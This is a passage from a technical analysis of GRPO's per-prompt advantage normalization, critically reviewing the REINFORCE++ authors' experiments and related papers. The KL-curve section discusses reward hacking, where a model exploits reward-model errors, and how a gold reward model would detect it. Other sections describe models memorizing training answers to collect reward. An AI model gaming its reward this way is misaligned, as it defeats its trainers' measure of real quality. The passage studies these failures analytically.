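Let $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ be the direction that makes answer $i$ more probable, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the averages of these directions over the correct and the wrong answers. Without scaling, each correct answer has an advantage of $1-\mu$ and each wrong one $-\mu$. Correct answers make up a fraction $\mu$ of the group, so the prompt's update is

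$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \mu)\, s_i = \mu(1-\mu)\,\bar s_+ - (1-\mu)\mu\,\bar s_- = \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

GRPO divides every advantage by σ, which leaves

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

The difference $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ between correct and wrong answers is the same under both formulas. Per-prompt scaling changes only its multiplier, from σ² to σ. The identity holds for any model and group size, as long as the rewards are 0 or 1 and the model has not changed since it generated the answers.

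For REINFORCE++ with group baseline, the multiplier is σ² times a constant, so prompts have the same relative weights as with no scaling. In plain REINFORCE++, differences in difficulty between prompts add noise to the updates but have little effect on the average update.

If the contrast has the same length for all three prompts in the earlier batch, which had seven, four and one correct answers out of eight, the multipliers give the following shares of the total update.

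| | 7 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 1 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation σ | 0.331 | 0.500 | 0.331 |
| Share with per-prompt scaling (σ) | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| Share with batch-wide or no scaling (σ²) | 23% | 53% | 23% |

In a language model the contrast can be longer for some prompts than for others, so the actual shares will differ. Switching from batch-wide to per-prompt scaling still raises the weight of the two lopsided groups by a factor of 1.5 relative to the evenly split one.

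### The objective behind the division

As the group grows, μ approaches the success rate p and σ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average unscaled update for a prompt is then $\nabla_\theta\, p$, the gradient of its success rate. Per-prompt scaling turns it into

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \left( 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} \right).$$

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, concluded from this that GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while RLOO and the mean-only advantage do so on the average of $p$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived the same function in the same month.

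GRPO weights a small gain in a prompt's success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Raising the success rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.020 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 5% to 6% adds 0.044. Under the plain objective, both gains count equally. Statisticians have long used the arcsine transformation to make the variance of an observed proportion nearly constant, whatever the true proportion is.

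Other divisors correspond to other objectives. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) expresses advantage rules generally as the centered reward times a function c(p), so the contrast has weight c(p)·p(1 − p) and a unit of success rate has weight c(p). The table lists the results for large groups. The log-odds row comes from Davis and Recht, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that approaches the last row.

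| Divisor of the centered reward | Weight on the contrast | Weight on a unit of success rate | Objective for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or batch standard deviation | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | $p$ |
| Group standard deviation | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
| Group variance | 1 | $1/(p(1-p))$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| Group mean | $1-p$ | $1/p$ | $\log p$ |

All four objectives increase with p, so a model that could learn to answer every prompt correctly would maximize all of them. The objectives can produce different models when training stops before that point, or when prompts share parameters and improving on some makes the model worse on others. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the transformed objectives to p itself. They compare the decision to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the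 task.

Whether the arcsine weighting is a bias therefore depends on the goal. It is a bias if the goal is to maximize the average success rate of single answers. But many mathematics and coding benchmarks report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the gradient of Pass@K weights a change in a prompt's success rate $p$ by $K(1-p)^{K-1}$. For K = 4, the weight is 3.4 at a success rate of 5%, 0.5 at 50% and 0.0005 at 95%. Per-prompt scaling moves the update toward the Pass@K weighting on hard prompts and away from it on easy ones.

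### Evenly split prompts still get the largest update

If contrasts are equally long, an evenly split prompt moves the model most even under GRPO, because the multiplier σ in the identity is largest for an evenly split group and falls as the split becomes more lopsided. Per-prompt scaling only makes that prompt's lead smaller than it would be without scaling. Descriptions of the difficulty bias often overstate this effect. *What Broke & Why* says that GRPO "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided" and nearly whispers about the contested ones, which is the reverse of what the identity shows.

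The average absolute advantage in a group is 2σ, which is 0.66 when one of eight answers is correct and 1.00 when half are. The confusion probably comes from looking at one advantage at a time. The single correct answer has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.00 for a correct answer in an even split, but the seven wrong answers have only −0.38 each.

Researchers have also used the term "difficulty bias" for the opposite complaint. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, objected that GRPO gives very hard and very easy questions too little weight because it weights the contrast by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *MCPO* (2026) calls the same pattern a severe misallocation. Both papers agree with *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* on the formula, but they judge it against equal weight for every contrast rather than equal weight for every unit of success rate.

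The two complaints call for opposite remedies. Dr. GRPO weights the contrast by p(1 − p), which worsens the imbalance Li and colleagues object to, although they write that it reduces it. Between success rates of 50% and 10%, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ falls by 40% and p(1 − p) by 64%. The p(1 − p) curve looks flatter on the same axes because it is lower, but training depends on the ratio between prompts' weights.

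Their experiment also counts against Dr. GRPO. They removed the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ from GRPO's objective, so that every contrast had a weight of 1, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. By the table above, this amounts to maximizing the log-odds, which favors extreme prompts even more than GRPO does. The share of questions the model always answered correctly rose faster than under standard GRPO, and the share it never answered correctly was lower. The experiment covers only one model, and because the removed factor never exceeds one half, removing it also at least doubles every gradient. Depending on the optimizer, larger steps could explain part of the speedup. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that GRPO already gives extreme prompts a harmful amount of weight.

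### Hard and easy prompts gain equally

Dividing by σ gives the same extra weight to a prompt with a 5% success rate as to one with a 95% success rate, because $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the same for both. It therefore does not single out easy prompts, which Hu and colleagues say per-prompt normalization overfits. Whether easy or hard prompts get more of the extra weight in total depends on which are more common in the training set.

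Rules that favor only one end of the success-rate range use an asymmetric factor. Dividing by the group mean weights a change in a prompt's success rate p by 1/p, which is 20 at a success rate of 5% and close to 1 at 95%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* criticizes GRPO because its weight rises again as the success rate approaches 100%. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes a weight that stays finite near 100%. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyze a simpler fix, multiplying GRPO's advantages by the group's share of wrong answers, which preserves most of the weight on hard prompts and removes most of it from easy ones.

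Measurements from training suggest that hard prompts get slightly more of the extra weight. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 prompts in three difficulty classes across five GRPO runs of 120 steps, with eight answers per prompt. With eight answers, the factor 1/σ can only range from 2 to 3.02 in a mixed group.

| Prompt class | Share of groups that were silent | Average 1/σ in mixed groups |
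|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 68.2% | 2.84 |
| Learnable | 53.2% | 2.66 |
| Easy | 21.3% | 2.43 |

When an "unlearnable" prompt produced a mixed group, per-prompt scaling multiplied its update by a factor 17% larger than for an easy prompt. The easy prompts evidently did not have pass rates close to 100%, since most of their groups contained a mistake. They produced usable updates far more often than the hard prompts because fewer of their groups consisted of answers with the same reward, and the divisor does not affect how often that happens.

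### Advantages stay bounded as the deviation shrinks

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a small group standard deviation can result in unstable gradients. With rewards of 0 and 1, however, the deviation σ is either zero or at least $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, where G is the number of answers in the group. It takes this minimum nonzero value when a single answer is correct or a single answer is wrong. That answer then has an advantage of the largest possible magnitude, $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight answers and 7.94 for 64. When all the answers receive the same reward, σ is zero, but implementations add a small constant ε to the divisor, so the advantages are zero. Davis and Recht show that raising ε moves GRPO's objective from the arcsine back toward the plain success rate.

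The update as a whole is even more tightly bounded, because its multiplier on the contrast is σ, which is at most one half and shrinks as the group becomes more lopsided. But with graded rewards, such as reward model scores, σ can be tiny without being zero, and dividing by it then magnifies trivial differences between answers.

The formula $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ does grow without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, but only because it assumes infinitely many answers. Davis and Recht derived an exact version for finite groups. Pick one answer, and let $s$ be the number of correct answers among the other $G-1$. The gap between the advantage this answer has if it is correct and the one it has if it is wrong is

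$$\varphi_s = \sqrt{\frac{G-s-1}{s+1}} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{G-s}}.$$

Averaging this gap over the possible values of $s$ gives the weight on a unit of success rate,

$$w_G(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1} \varphi_s \binom{G-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{G-1-s},$$

and the expected update is exactly $w_G(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$ for any model. The same calculation for the mean-only advantage gives a weight of (G − 1)/G at every success rate. The table shows GRPO's weights relative to a prompt with a success rate of 50%.

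| Success rate | Infinitely many answers | Eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% or 75% | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| 10% or 90% | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 5% or 95% | 2.29 | 1.33 |
| 1% or 99% | 5.03 | 1.41 |

With eight answers, the relative weight never exceeds 1.43, however easy or hard the prompt is. At very low success rates, almost every mixed group has exactly one correct answer, and that answer's advantage is 2.65. An even harder prompt only makes such groups rarer, an effect the plain objective already includes. The difficulty bias is therefore much weaker at common group sizes than the arcsine formula implies, and it grows with the number of answers sampled per prompt.

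### How much weight moves on a real problem set

The total effect also depends on how many prompts are extreme. Bay and Yearick estimated what share of the total update would come from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. They used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Per-prompt scaling | No scaling |
|---|---|---|
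| Extreme problems, large-group formula | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| Problems between 40% and 60%, large-group formula | 17.5% | 22.8% |
| Extreme problems, simulated training with eight answers | 17.0% | 14.3% |

The large-group formula nearly doubles the share of extreme problems, but their share rises by less than three percentage points in the simulation, which uses a realistic group size.

Bay and Yearick's simulation used a separate one-parameter policy for each problem instead of a language model. The parameter is the log-odds of a correct answer, and the 6,000 starting success rates came from Big-Math. With these policies, the contrast is exactly 1 for every group, and learning one problem doesn't affect the others. The percentages describe the multipliers correctly but leave out any differences in the contrast, which can't be calculated from success rates.

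On Big-Math, silent groups remove more weight than the choice of divisor redistributes. A group is silent when its $G$ samples are all correct or all wrong, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Averaging this probability over the problem set gives the following values.

| Answers per prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

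As a check, Bay and Yearick drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts, and 43% of the groups were silent. Llama solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none. The formula treats these problems as certain successes and certain failures, so its average cannot fall below 11.2%, although some of them would produce a mixed group in a larger sample.

In the simulation, the proportion of silent groups rose toward one during training as the policies mastered their problems. It can also rise because a model fails on every problem. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run in which 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point. If the loss includes a KL penalty, silent groups still pull the model toward the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines this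 effect on 190 competition problems that a small model got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts, and finds that the penalty dominates the update.

Silent groups are also the main reason that small groups weaken the arcsine weighting. With eight answers, a prompt with a 50% success rate gets on average 93% of the update that the large-group formula predicts, while one with a 5% success rate gets 54%. Bay and Yearick calculate that the first prompt needs 11 answers to reach 95% of the predicted update, and the second needs 69.

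### The case for dividing

The same simulation provides an argument for per-prompt scaling. After 150 steps, the quarter of problems that started out hardest averaged a success rate of 0.99 with scaling and 0.88 without. A third version used fresh samples to replace groups whose answers all received the same reward, as the GRPO variant DAPO does. It learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many answers.

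Much of the gap between 0.99 and 0.88 may come from step size. At the same learning rate and with eight answers per prompt, the exact weights make GRPO's average update 2.1 times as large as the unscaled one for a prompt with a 50% success rate, and 2.8 times as large for one with a 5% success rate. Most of the speedup on hard problems therefore applies to all problems, and a higher learning rate would also provide it. Only the remaining factor of 1.33 comes from favoring extreme prompts. Language-model training usually uses the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so the part of the gain common to all problems may not carry over. The problems in the simulation also shared no parameters, so the extra weight on hard problems did not hurt the others.

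Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, offer a theoretical defense of per-prompt scaling. Gradient ascent has to take small steps where the objective's curvature is high, meaning its slope changes quickly, and can safely take large ones where the curvature is low. Ge and colleagues show that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). The curvature is therefore low for prompts that the model almost always or almost never gets right, so those prompts can take longer steps. Per-prompt scaling lengthens their steps, and Ge and colleagues interpret it as an adaptive step size for each prompt.

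Dividing by σ, as GRPO does, follows from a bound on the largest curvature over the whole step. Ge and colleagues can guarantee only that the curvature stays below a constant times σ within a distance proportional to σ. The bound on the curvature at a single point would suggest dividing by the variance p(1 − p) instead, but it doesn't account for how the curvature can change during the step.

They then compare how fast the gradient is guaranteed to shrink during training. The proof covers a simplified model in which each prompt has exactly one correct answer, the answer probabilities depend on fixed features of prompt and answer, and the trainer knows the exact gradient. GRPO's upper bound is that of unscaled REINFORCE multiplied by

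$$C = \tfrac{5}{2} \times \text{the average of } \sigma \text{ over prompts and steps}.$$

GRPO has the better guarantee when C is below 1, which requires an average σ below 0.4. If every prompt had a success rate of 50%, C would be 1.25 and GRPO's guarantee would be worse. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, C would be 0.98 and the two guarantees would be nearly equal. GRPO's guarantee is much better only when most prompts have success rates near 0 or 1. Ge and colleagues measured C while training a seven-billion-parameter model and found that it fell below 1 early on and ended at 0.47. A smaller upper bound does not prove faster learning, since either method may do better than its bound.

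The theorem also assumes that prompts have orthogonal features, which means that an update on one prompt leaves the model's answers to all others unchanged. This rules out the problem that critics of the difficulty bias worry about, where a longer step on one prompt harms the model's answers to another. Ge and colleagues call the assumption mild in their 2025 conference abstract. In the 2026 version, they measured the angles between the gradients of different prompts while training a model on GSM8K. The gradients were nearly orthogonal at the start but became increasingly aligned or opposed, and by the end the assumption no longer held.

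Ge and colleagues prove a second guarantee that does not assume orthogonality, but for a modified method that selects each prompt with probability proportional to its σ and then applies GRPO's scaled update. A prompt with a small σ gets a longer step but is selected less often, and the two effects cancel exactly in the average update. The expected update therefore again points along the gradient of the plain success rate. This supports adapting the step size to each prompt, but not giving extreme prompts more total weight, as standard GRPO does.

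The link between curvature and reward variance has some support outside the simplified model. Ge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between a prompt's reward variance and an estimate of its curvature when they measured both at the same point in training. The correlation vanished when they measured the two at different points, which suggests that a useful step size has to follow the model's current success rate. Their theory predicts a gain from per-prompt scaling only while the prompts with mixed groups differ in σ. With eight answers per prompt, σ in mixed groups ranges only from 0.33 to 0.5, so the divisors differ by at most a factor of about 1.5.

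## The REINFORCE++ authors' own experiments

Hu and colleagues expect per-prompt normalization to do more damage than such modest differences in weight would suggest. Under GRPO or RLOO, an answer gets a positive advantage if it scores above the average of the other answers to the same prompt. They hypothesize that this comparison teaches the model the highest-scoring answer to each training prompt, especially the simple ones, and teaches it to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To avoid this, they use a batch-wide baseline and, in the original method, sample only one answer per prompt so that each batch covers more prompts. They also report that dividing by the group standard deviation destabilized training and worsened overfitting to easier prompts, but they give no figures.

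The hypothesis is as much about centering as scaling, and most of the experiments change both at once. They compare GRPO with a complete alternative method, which also handles the KL penalty differently and sometimes samples a different number of answers. The KL entries in the table follow from the methods' definitions.

| Experiment | Compared with GRPO | Centering | Answers per prompt | KL penalty |
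|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | REINFORCE++ | differs | GRPO 4, REINFORCE++ 1 | in the loss for GRPO, in the reward for REINFORCE++ |
| Chat | REINFORCE++ with group baseline | same | several for both | in the loss for both, different estimators |
| Thirty AIME questions | REINFORCE++ | differs | not stated | loss for GRPO, reward for REINFORCE++ |
| Logic puzzles | REINFORCE++ | differs | not stated | loss for GRPO, reward for REINFORCE++ |
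| Base model on MATH | REINFORCE++ | differs | 8 for both | loss for GRPO, reward for REINFORCE++ |
| Tool use | REINFORCE++ with group baseline | same | 16 for both | in the loss for both, different estimators |

Hu and colleagues report one score per method in each comparison, with no error bars or repeated training runs. They acknowledge that they left RLOO and ReMax out of the reasoning experiments because of limited computing power.

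### Chat training with a reward model

The chat experiment started from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, after supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers. The reward model was trained on about 700,000 pairs of answers labeled with human preferences, and reinforcement learning then used 20,000 prompts. Hu and colleagues tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which another language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. They also tested mathematics with GSM8K and MATH, and programming with HumanEval and MBPP.

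| Method | Arena-Hard score | Average length in tokens | Average of the four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 46.7 | 832 | 85.45 |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | 44.2 | 834 | 83.12 |
| GRPO | 46.8 | 860 | 83.46 |
| RLOO | 44.6 | 866 | 82.67 |
| ReMax | 45.1 | 805 | 83.30 (printed as 84.05) |

On Arena-Hard, GRPO and REINFORCE++ are tied. Hu and colleagues divide each score by the average answer length, which puts REINFORCE++ ahead with 0.0561 points per token against 0.0544. Some correction for length is reasonable because the judge tends to give longer answers higher scores. But dividing by length is too crude, because a model that wrote answers half as long and scored only 30 would beat every method in the table.

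The second and eighth versions of the paper report a score of 44.2 for the variant with group baseline. The late 2025 version omits this result, perhaps because its abstract recommends the variant for complex reasoning and plain REINFORCE++ for chat. The result matters for the argument about normalization because no other chat comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the divisor. GRPO and this variant both sample several answers per prompt and subtract the group mean, and apart from the KL estimator, they differ only in the divisor. GRPO, which uses the per-prompt divisor, scored 2.6 points higher.

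RLOO fits the same pattern. Within one batch, it updates the model in the same direction as the group-baseline variant, and their scores differ by only 0.4 points. If anything, the Arena-Hard results favor dividing by the group standard deviation, but they are too noisy to establish that it is better. If each of the 500 requests counts as one win or loss, a score near 46 has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the scores in the table span only 2.6 points.

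On the four other tests, REINFORCE++ leads GRPO by two points on average. About 70% of that gap comes from HumanEval, where REINFORCE++ solved 141 of the 164 programming problems and GRPO solved 132. On GSM8K, both methods scored 96.21. The group-baseline variant is again slightly behind GRPO, so these results do not support the batch-wide divisor either. The advantage of plain REINFORCE++, if it is real, would have to come from its centering, its greater variety of prompts or its KL penalty.

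The scores are also puzzlingly high. All five methods score about 96% on GSM8K and between 72% and 75% on MATH, while Meta reported 79.6% and 30.0% for its own chat version of Llama-3-8B. The results in the table may come from a different starting model.

### What the KL curves can show

During chat training, GRPO earned more reward than REINFORCE++ throughout, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose much faster. Hu and colleagues conclude that GRPO was hacking the reward. But KL divergence measures only how far a model has moved from the reference, and quickly learning something useful would also raise it. Despite its extra reward, GRPO scored no higher than REINFORCE++ on Arena-Hard, as one would expect from hacking, but it scored no lower either. GRPO may have been changing the model in the same way as REINFORCE++, only faster.

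The penalty could explain part of the difference. Let $x = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the probability of a sampled token under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. In GRPO, the penalty pushes the token's log-probability in proportion to $x - 1$. With the estimator that Hu and colleagues prefer, it pushes in proportion to $\log x$. If training has made a token ten times as likely as it was under the reference, $x$ is 0.1, so GRPO's factor is −0.9 and the logarithmic one is −2.3. As $x$ falls further, GRPO's factor stays below 1 in magnitude, while the magnitude of $\log x$ keeps growing. REINFORCE++ also uses the logarithm, inside the reward. At the same β, GRPO therefore restrains the model less on tokens that training has made more likely.

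Normalization can widen this gap. When the reward model's scores for one prompt are close together, GRPO magnifies their differences but leaves the penalty unchanged. This effect would come from per-prompt scaling, but a larger β could offset it on average.

To show reward hacking, an experiment needs a second measure of quality that training does not optimize, such as human judgments or a "gold" reward model, usually a stronger one that stands in for them. If the training reward keeps rising while the second measure stalls or falls, the model is hacking the reward. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model would show whether one hacks more at the same distance or only moves away faster, and several runs per method would show how much of the difference is chance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar design,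 with a gold model and, for several methods, three random seeds.

*GARDO* (2025) supports the claim that per-prompt scaling encourages reward hacking, at least with graded rewards. In its experiments on image generators, GRPO without a KL penalty reached a high reward on the measure it was trained on but did badly on others, including aesthetic quality and image diversity. Removing the standard deviation from the advantage improved the scores on these unseen measures and largely preserved the training reward, though it did not solve the problem by itself. This evidence is more direct than the KL curves, but the experiments did not use language models or test a batch-wide divisor.

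### Thirty competition questions

Hu and colleagues got their most dramatic result from their smallest experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, on the 30 questions of AIME-24, the 2024 edition of an American school competition, and tested it on the 30 questions from 2025.

| | AIME-24 (training) | AIME-25, Pass@1 | AIME-25, Pass@16 | Average answer length |
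|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 30 tokens |
| REINFORCE++ | 71.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 425 tokens |

The GRPO model had plainly memorized the answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 30 tokens are enough to state one but not to derive it. On new questions the model did no better than random guessing, where sixteen different guesses would include the right answer 1.6% of the time.

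The model trained with REINFORCE++ also memorized its training questions, though less completely. It got 71% of them right but only 2.5% of comparable new ones, so it learned little mathematics from them and may even have lost some ability. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the same model scored 6.7% on AIME-25 before any reinforcement learning. Both trained models score lower than that, though the comparison is rough because prompts and sampling settings affect such scores.

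The case for REINFORCE++ therefore rests on its Pass@16 of 40.0, and that number is hard to reconcile with the Pass@1 of 2.5. If every question had a 2.5% chance of a correct answer, sixteen attempts would solve a fraction

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{16} = 0.33$$

of them on average. Differences in difficulty only lower this figure, because repeated successes on the easy questions don't count. AIME questions differ a great deal in difficulty, so the expected value should be well below 33%. Exactly 40.0 is sixteen times 2.5, which a model can reach only if it never solves the same question twice in sixteen attempts. The two scores may come from different sampling settings, or one of them may be a mistake.

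The model had probably also seen many of the training questions during pretraining, perhaps with their answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem's text and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 57% of the AIME-24 problems but only 17% of the AIME-25 problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar gap, 53% against 10%. If the model has memorized a problem, recalling the answer can be an easier way to earn reward than working it out. This affects both methods, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to training on unfamiliar problems.

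Hu and colleagues also plotted the scores on 15 of the training questions. These reached 100% within a few steps under GRPO, but typically took 10 to 20 steps under REINFORCE++. The curves don't show whether GRPO generalized worse than REINFORCE++ at the same stage of learning. A better comparison would have tested the GRPO model on AIME-25 when it first reached 71% on the training questions, or kept training the REINFORCE++ model until it reached 95%.

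The advantage formulas do not predict a large difference in speed early in training. Wang and colleagues found that the untrained model solves about 12% of AIME-24. In a batch with that success rate, REINFORCE++ gives a correct answer an advantage of about 2.7. GRPO with eight answers per question gives 2.65 when one of them is correct. Once the batch is 70% correct, a first correct answer to a difficult question gets an advantage of only 0.65 under REINFORCE++ but still 2.65 under GRPO, which may help GRPO learn the last few questions.

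GRPO does not always fail on tiny training sets, either. Wang and colleagues used it to train the same model on between one and 16 problems, and its AIME-25 score rose from 6.7% to between 9.6% and 12.9%. Training on 1,209 problems raised it to 14.6%. With a smaller model and a single problem, training accuracy was close to 100% before step 100, but test accuracy kept improving for more than a thousand steps. Eventually the model's answers to the training problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate. Quickly reaching a perfect training score therefore does not by itself show harmful overfitting.

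Their setup favored GRPO in some ways. They chose checkpoints by benchmark score, rewarded varied output with an extra loss term, and used at least one problem that the untrained model could almost solve. AIME questions are much harder, so lucky guesses made without any reasoning may make up a larger share of the first rewarded answers. The contrast suggests that the collapse in Hu and colleagues' experiment depended on the questions and settings, not on per-prompt normalization alone.

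A difference in test scores as large as 40.0 against 0.4 is too big to be ordinary sampling noise in the evaluation, if the 40.0 is right. Chance in training could still explain it, since a single run may or may not find the shortcut of stating the number directly. At most, the experiment shows that a model trained with GRPO can memorize a handful of repeated questions faster than one trained with REINFORCE++. Ordinary training uses thousands of prompts and repeats each far less often.

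### Logic puzzles

A larger test used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements. Puzzles with more characters are harder. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a general model that can handle long texts, using the same hyperparameters for both methods. They tested the models on puzzles with up to eight characters. The training data had no eight-character puzzles.

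GRPO scored slightly higher on puzzles with two or three people, and REINFORCE++ scored higher on those with four or more. With eight people, REINFORCE++ scored 36 and GRPO scored 20. Averaged over all sizes, REINFORCE++ scored 62.1 and GRPO scored 55.7. This is the best evidence in the paper for plain REINFORCE++. The puzzles are generated, so memorized test questions are less of a concern than with the competition problems. The gap also widens with difficulty, as the hypothesis predicts.

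The training curves fit the overfitting hypothesis less well. GRPO's reward rose quickly and then leveled off, while REINFORCE++'s rose more slowly and settled at a higher value. An overfitted model does better on its training prompts and worse on new ones. GRPO ended up worse on both, which looks more like training that stopped improving early.

Answer length may be part of the reason. The GRPO model wrote about 600 tokens per answer and the REINFORCE++ model about 1,000. Hu and colleagues read the shorter answers as a hint of memorization or superficial reasoning. Whatever caused them, short answers would hurt most on the largest puzzles, because a puzzle with eight people requires checking more combinations than one with three. The original GRPO loss also divides by answer length, which strengthens the push toward short correct answers. Hu and colleagues state that they varied only the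 advantage function, which would rule out the length division as a cause if their implementation computed the loss the same way for both methods.

Even if repeated runs showed the same difference, it could come from centering, scaling or the KL penalty. A run with the group-baseline variant would have separated the effects of centering and scaling.

### Training a base model on MATH

Hu and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly with reinforcement learning, on about 8,000 of the harder problems from the MATH training set. Both methods used 32 questions per step with eight answers each, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and β = 0.001. Because the numbers of questions and answers match, this comparison is better controlled than the one in chat, but the methods still differ in both centering and scaling.

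| | AIME-24 | AMC-23 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.96 | 59.22 | 73.00 |
| REINFORCE++ | 21.04 | 60.47 | 72.00 |

GRPO leads by five problems out of 500 on MATH-500, whose problems are like those used in training, while REINFORCE++ leads on the two competitions. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GRPO overfits and REINFORCE++ generalizes better.

The REINFORCE++ paper labels the competition scores Pass@8, but they look like plain averages over sixteen attempts per question. AIME-24 has 30 questions, so sixteen attempts at each would make 480 answers, and the scores of 18.96% and 21.04% match 91 and 101 correct answers. The AMC-23 scores match 379 and 387 correct answers out of 640, which would be sixteen attempts at 40 questions. If so, REINFORCE++ leads by ten correct answers on AIME-24 and eight on AMC-23.

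Such leads are within the noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that a single AIME question is worth 3.3 points in one pass through the test, and finds that scores on small benchmarks vary by 5 to 15 points between random seeds. Averaging over several attempts reduces the noise, but even with sixteen attempts per question on AIME-24, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for the difference between two models, which is larger than the observed difference of 2.1. If the scores were actually Pass@8, the noise would be greater still, since *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 5.5 points for Pass@8 on AIME-24 with eight attempts per question.

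The choice of model weakens the MATH-500 result too. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 55% of the problems word for word. They also found that training this model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy noticeably, while on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards gave steady gains. A one-point difference between two sensible methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, since even random rewards can raise the score.

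### Tool use

In a later version of the paper, Hu and colleagues added an experiment in which the model can run Python code while solving competition problems. They compared GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE++ with group baseline. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with 16 answers per question and rewards of 0 and 1, made each update on fresh answers, and filtered out silent groups. Scores are averages over 32 attempts per question.

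| Test | GRPO | PPO | REINFORCE++ with group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-24 | 31.66 | 30.20 | 30.83 |
| AIME-25 | 21.87 | 21.66 | 27.18 |
| HMMT 2025 | 16.97 | 15.00 | 17.91 |
| HMMT 2024 | 17.70 | 18.43 | 18.95 |
| CMIMC | 24.68 | 23.95 | 25.62 |
| Average | 22.58 | 21.85 | 24.10 |

GRPO and the group-baseline variant again center rewards in the same way and use the same number of answers per prompt, so they differ mainly in the divisor, and also in the KL estimator if the penalty was active. The divisor can have a larger effect here than in groups of eight. With 16 answers, the standard deviation of a mixed group ranges from 0.24 to 0.5, so GRPO can weight one prompt's centered rewards about twice as heavily as another's.

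The variant with the batch-wide divisor scores 1.5 points higher than GRPO on average. Hu and colleagues write that it wins on every benchmark, but GRPO is ahead on AIME-24. AIME-25 accounts for about 70% of the average lead, and the lead over the other four tests averages 0.6 points. The AIME-25 gap of 5.3 points is too large to be evaluation noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for 32 attempts on AIME-24, which implies about 1.7 for the difference between two models. But that figure only covers repeated tests of one finished model. Two training runs with the same method can also produce different models, and with only one run per method, we can't tell how much they differ.

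This is the paper's strongest result for the batch-wide divisor, and it is the opposite of the chat result. The two don't directly conflict, because the chat comparison used a reward model and this one used a checker. But one would expect per-prompt scaling to do the most harm when a reward model's scores differ only slightly, and GRPO still scored higher in the chat comparison. PPO came last here even though it usually scales its advantages over the batch too, so batch-wide scaling alone is not enough to produce the best score.

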